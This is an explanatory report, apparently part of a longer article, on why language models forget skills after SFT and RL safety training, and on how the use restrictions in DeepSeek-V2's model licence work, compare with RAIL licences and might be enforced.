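If mismatch causes the damage, RL should do less damage, because the model learns from its own answers. Two studies support this. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, then tested its older skills. When SFT and GRPO reached similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had kept more of their older skills. Models forgot more when their answers on the new task had moved further from the original model's, measured by KL divergence.

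The researchers tested the explanation on a small image-recognition network trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so there were many correct ways to answer. RL led to one close to the answers the network already tended to give, while SFT moved the network towards whichever labels the researchers had chosen. When they chose the labels closest to those original answers, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore comes from the answers it trains on, and a developer can get the same advantage with SFT by choosing the examples well.

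Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. When they removed the KL penalty from GRPO, it still caused about as little forgetting in most cases. SFT caused substantially less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but using answers from only the original model was not enough. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a related explanation using a simplified mathematical model, in which SFT on entirely correct examples still causes forgetting because the model also learns their style.

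V2's scores don't fit this pattern neatly. The average over MMLU, BBH, C-Eval and CMMLU was 80.8 for both the base model and Chat (SFT), then fell to 79.3 after RL, so most of the loss came during RL, which should cause less forgetting. Differences between the experiments and V2's training could explain this. The experiments trained models on one narrow task at a time and rewarded objectively correct answers, whereas a reward model trained on preferences can favour qualities unrelated to exam performance. V2's 1.5 million SFT examples probably covered many subjects, which would have reduced forgetting at that stage. V2 is also far larger than the models in either study, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their result holds at the largest scales.

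The alignment tax that Ouyang and colleagues reported also arose in RL with a learned reward, so V2 is not the only exception. The choice of preference data may affect the tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted training examples into five groups by estimated risk and found that forgetting rose with risk, reaching 3.48% in the riskiest group on one measure. A developer could leave out the riskiest examples.

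### Removing the conflict during RL

Sun and colleagues' method, published in November 2026, tries to prevent the tax during training. It uses GRPO with separate rewards for recognising harmful requests, keeping the reasoning and answer free of harmful content, keeping the two consistent, and giving a useful answer. Another model grades these against written guidelines. The training also includes mathematics, code and general problems with answers that can be checked.

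At each step, the method works out one direction of change that would improve safety, $g_s$, and another that would improve reasoning, $g_r$. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety update:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r \rangle}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r \quad \text{when } \langle g_s, g_r \rangle < 0.$$

Suppose the model has only two adjustable numbers, reasoning improves along (1, 0), and safety improves along (−1, 2). The safety update would lower the first number and make reasoning worse, so the method changes the update to (0, 2). The model still becomes safer, but more slowly than with the full update.

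Sun and colleagues write that this effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their results show a small tax in some cases. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average over five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, and the LiveCodeBench score fell by 6 points. The averages for the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models rose slightly. The mathematical guarantee covers only the immediate effect of small steps on the kinds of problem in the training data.

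Their comparison with ordinary GRPO, the algorithm V2 used, is more useful for judging V2. When they rewarded the same three models for giving safe answers, with no special protection for reasoning, the averages fell by 1.7, 3.8 and 0.9 points. STAR-1, which uses SFT, lowered them by 2.5, 4.0 and 4.7 points. Losses of a few points therefore seem normal for safety training with GRPO, and V2's falls of 0.6 to 2.9 points are similar, although they came from broader training.

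The team also applied the full method to DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter R1. In a safety test, the share of harmful requests for which the model's reasoning was safe rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, about twice V2's loss on the same test after RL.

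## What does the licence forbid, and can it be enforced?

DeepSeek released V2 under two licences. The code is under the MIT License, an open-source licence that lets people use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The weights are under version 1.0 of the DeepSeek License Agreement (DeepSeek, 2023), dated 23 October 2023, more than six months before V2 came out. According to DeepSeek's model card, people may use both the base and chat models commercially.

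The agreement gives users a free, worldwide and perpetual right to copy, adapt and distribute the model, along with a licence to any DeepSeek patents they need. Anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses the patent licence. DeepSeek claims no rights in the text that users generate, but holds users responsible for it.

The copyright grant is "irrevocable" but subject to the licence's conditions, and no clause ends the grant if a user breaks a condition. A court might therefore have to decide whether that user loses the right to use the model or only owes damages.

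### The eleven restrictions

Attachment A lists eleven use-based restrictions, meaning terms that forbid particular uses of the model. They fall into five rough groups.

| Kind of use | What the licence forbids |
|---|---|
| Unlawful use | Breaking applicable law or infringing other people's lawful rights and interests; producing or spreading "inappropriate content" subject to regulatory requirements |
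| Military use | Military use "in any way" |
| Exploitation | Exploiting or harming minors; exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort a member's behaviour in a way likely to cause harm |
| Harmful information | Spreading verifiable falsehoods in order to harm others; generating or spreading personal information without authorisation or for unreasonable use; defaming, disparaging or harassing people |
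| Decisions and discrimination | Fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or change a binding obligation; discriminating against or harming people because of their social behaviour or personality; discriminating on legally protected grounds |

Some of these bans depend on the user's intent. The ban on falsehoods covers only those meant to harm others, so an honest mistake doesn't break it. The two discrimination clauses also cover uses that have a discriminatory effect, so an employer could unintentionally break them by using a biased hiring tool.

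The ban on "inappropriate content" is the vaguest of the licence's restrictions. It has no exception for research, even though safety testers deliberately try to make models produce such content. Read literally, it could cover the jailbreak tests that outside researchers ran on V3, which DeepSeek first released under the same licence.

No clause mentions biological weapons or cyberattacks. Both would normally fall under the general ban on unlawful use, and breaking into someone's computers would also infringe their rights. The omission matters more for preparatory work, such as writing malware without using it, because the legality of such work can vary by country.

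### The debt to Responsible AI Licenses

DeepSeek took most of the agreement from the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family of licences that combine free access with restrictions on use. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) date the idea to 2018. They found that RAIL licences covered 1% of the licensed models on the sharing site Hugging Face in September 2022 and 24% by January 2024. Restrictions like DeepSeek's were therefore common when the company adopted them.

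The closest source for DeepSeek's licence is CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), which covers the image generator Stable Diffusion. DeepSeek copied much of it almost word for word, including most of the preamble and seven of the eleven restrictions. It rewrote the clauses on unlawful use and personal information, and added the bans on military use and inappropriate content. It left out CompVis's restrictions on medical advice and on uses in justice, law enforcement, immigration and asylum. A clinic could therefore use V2 to interpret test results without breaking a specific clause, although medical law would still apply.

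BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, published a related licence with thirteen restrictions. These include bans on impersonating people without their consent and on presenting machine-generated content without disclosing its origin, neither of which is in DeepSeek's list. Some of the other licences that McDuff and colleagues compared also mention malware or nuclear weapons technology in their restrictions.

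### Who has to pass the restrictions on?

Anyone who distributes V2 must include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in their agreement with users (paragraph 4a) and require those users to comply (paragraph 5). Distribution includes offering the model as an online service, so a company can't avoid these duties by keeping the weights on its own servers.

The duties also apply to derivatives of V2, which include both modified copies and other models trained on V2's answers to perform similarly, a technique called distillation. A distilled model counts as a derivative even if it contains none of V2's weights.

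Suppose a software company fine-tunes V2 and sells access to a benefits office, which uses the model to reject claims without an official reviewing them. The company owes DeepSeek no fee, but it must put the licence's restrictions in its contract with the office, tell the office that they apply, and give it a copy of the licence. It must also mark the files it changed.

The office owes the company whatever their contract requires. If that contract includes the restrictions, and the rejections damage claimants' legal rights, the office breaks the restriction on fully automated decisions. It would have a defence if an official made the final decision in each case, but the defence would be weak if the official approved every rejection without reading it.

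The office may owe DeepSeek the same duty directly, because the licence defines "You" to include anyone who uses the model. DeepSeek would probably still have to show that the office had agreed to the licence.

The licence is less clear about what the company must do when it learns of the violation. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell examined the same wording in BigScience's licence. Mitchell points out that a company must make the restrictions enforceable, which is different from having to enforce them. The duty to "require" compliance could mean calling out violators, threatening to sue them or actually suing, and Mitchell could argue for more than one reading.

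DeepSeek would therefore have a fairly clear complaint if the company had left the restrictions out of its contract, but a doubtful one if the company had included them and then ignored the violation.

The rejected claimants have the least protection under the licence, although they are the people harmed. No clause expressly lets them sue, and Mitchell doesn't know whether a court would recognise such a right. They would probably do better to challenge the decisions under benefits or discrimination law.

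### The case for restrictions, and the open-source objection

In the preamble, DeepSeek says the restrictions are meant to counter misuse while promoting "open and responsible research". In its announcement and guide, *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the RAIL Initiative says restrictions can deter people even if nobody is actively enforcing them, because enforcement remains possible. It also advises users with a harmless but forbidden purpose to ask the licensor for permission. McDuff and colleagues argue that governments regulate slowly and that licences can fill part of the gap in the meantime.

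The licence is most likely to deter users such as the benefits office, which is easy to identify and probably has a lawyer who reads contracts. An anonymous harasser has much less to fear. Mitchell makes a similar point, and suggests that a licence meant to stop abuse could also require companies to report suspected violations and act on them, and let victims sue.

Critics object that software with such restrictions isn't open source. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition forbids a licence from restricting use in a particular "field of endeavor", and DeepSeek's ban on military use is such a restriction. A user called JLouisBiz raised this on the Hugging Face page for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which has the same licence. The post, *Please make it truly Open Source*, asked DeepSeek to change the licence or stop calling the model open source. JLouisBiz had one of DeepSeek's own models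 write the clause-by-clause analysis, so it isn't legal authority, but it is right about this rule.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) accept in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that use restrictions contradict the freedoms the open-source community values, although several of these researchers helped create RAIL. Supporters and critics of these restrictions disagree mainly about whether preventing misuse is worth giving up the freedom to use software for any purpose. The answer depends partly on how much misuse the restrictions prevent.

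### Could DeepSeek enforce the licence?

DeepSeek would first have to find out about a violation. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for tracking whether users follow these licences are "severely lacking". Existing software can detect that a product includes particular code, but may be less able to show how people use that code. Fingerprints hidden in a model or watermarks in its text might eventually help trace misuse.

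Paragraph 7 reserves DeepSeek's right to restrict violators' use of the model, "remotely or otherwise". DeepSeek can do this on its own service by closing an account, but the right is much less useful against someone who has downloaded the weights, because the model can run without any connection to DeepSeek. DeepSeek can't recall those copies, and taking down the download page would not affect them. DeepSeek also removed two terms from CompVis's version of the paragraph, one that let the licensor update the model remotely and one that required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

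Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that licences like this one would hold up well in US courts. An ordinary open-source licence depends on copyright. Copying the software without permission is infringement, so anyone who breaks the conditions risks losing that permission and being liable, even if they never signed a contract. But Henderson and Lemley think model weights are probably not protected by copyright in most cases. Although people choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the individual weights. Weights are also functional, and US copyright doesn't cover methods of operation.

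Without copyright, DeepSeek would have to rely mainly on contract law, which binds only those who agreed to the contract. If someone reposts the weights under a different licence, the next person to download them may never have accepted Attachment A. The rule on distillation has the same problem, because a developer who trains a model on a public collection of V2's answers may have had no dealings with DeepSeek.

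In the United States, contract claims may also fail because federal copyright law can override a contract that works like a private copyright. Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses are more likely to survive such a challenge than bans on building competing models, because harmful-use bans are more about protecting the public than about copying. Their view somewhat strengthens the case for enforcing Attachment A, which does not ban competition.

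Chinese law governs the licence, which gives exclusive jurisdiction to the courts where DeepSeek's Hangzhou company is based. A foreign user would have to defend a claim there, and DeepSeek might then need a court in the user's country to enforce the judgment.

Chinese courts have begun to consider what protection a model's weights should have. The National Law Review reports that on 31 March 2025 the Beijing IP Court protected an image-transformation model belonging to Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, under unfair-competition law and rejected copyright protection. China Daily, apparently describing the same case, reports that the competitive advantage gained from a model's parameters and structure is a protectable interest.

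That reasoning would help DeepSeek most against a rival that copied its weights without permission. It is harder to apply to the benefits office, which doesn't compete with DeepSeek and hasn't weakened its market position. Against a user like that, DeepSeek's best claim would probably still be breach of contract.

Henderson and Lemley found that no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction over terms like these, although some had suspended accounts. Stable Diffusion is the most relevant example because DeepSeek copied so much of its licence. In their 2024 draft, Henderson and Lemley called Stable Diffusion one of the "perfect test cases". People had used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent, apparently in breach of its terms, but no private lawsuit followed. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the operators of websites that misused open models, but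 under public law, which doesn't depend on who agreed to a licence.

Henderson and Lemley think legislation should decide which uses of AI to forbid, partly because private terms can discourage legitimate research. Legislation would also apply to users who never accepted a licence. But it takes time to pass and differs between countries, while DeepSeek could attach one set of rules to every copy of V2 from its release.

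### The move to the MIT License

DeepSeek dropped the restrictions for R1, which it released under the MIT License in January 2025, a month after releasing V3 under the DeepSeek licence. A participant in *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes the company as saying that R1 was MIT licensed "for clear open access". DeepSeek also used the MIT License for later versions of V3, starting with the March 2025 update, and for V4 models. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that the weights released in September 2026 are also MIT licensed.

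The change removed all eleven restrictions and the duty to pass them on. It also removed the special rule for distilled models, DeepSeek's right to restrict use remotely, and the clause on Chinese law and the Hangzhou courts. Under the MIT License, the software company in the example could sell a modified R1 to the benefits office without mentioning automated decisions, and DeepSeek would have no claim against it under the licence. The claimants could still challenge the rejections under any public law that applied.

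Users lost an express patent grant in the change to the MIT License, which doesn't include one. The change also doesn't settle the wider argument about openness. The Open Source Initiative's separate standard for AI systems, the Open Source AI Definition, covers training data and code as well as weights, and McDuff and colleagues note that very few models meet it.

Stable Diffusion moved from a RAIL licence to an open-source one and back. McDuff and colleagues see this as a sign of uncertainty about terms that nobody has standardised or tested in court. By their count, 12.1% of models had RAIL licences in 2025, about half the share in the January 2024 count, though the two counts may not be directly comparable.

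DeepSeek's later choice did not change the terms for V2. V2's model card still places the weights under the 2023 agreement, so developers who build on V2 have to pass on restrictions that DeepSeek no longer attaches to its newer and more capable models.
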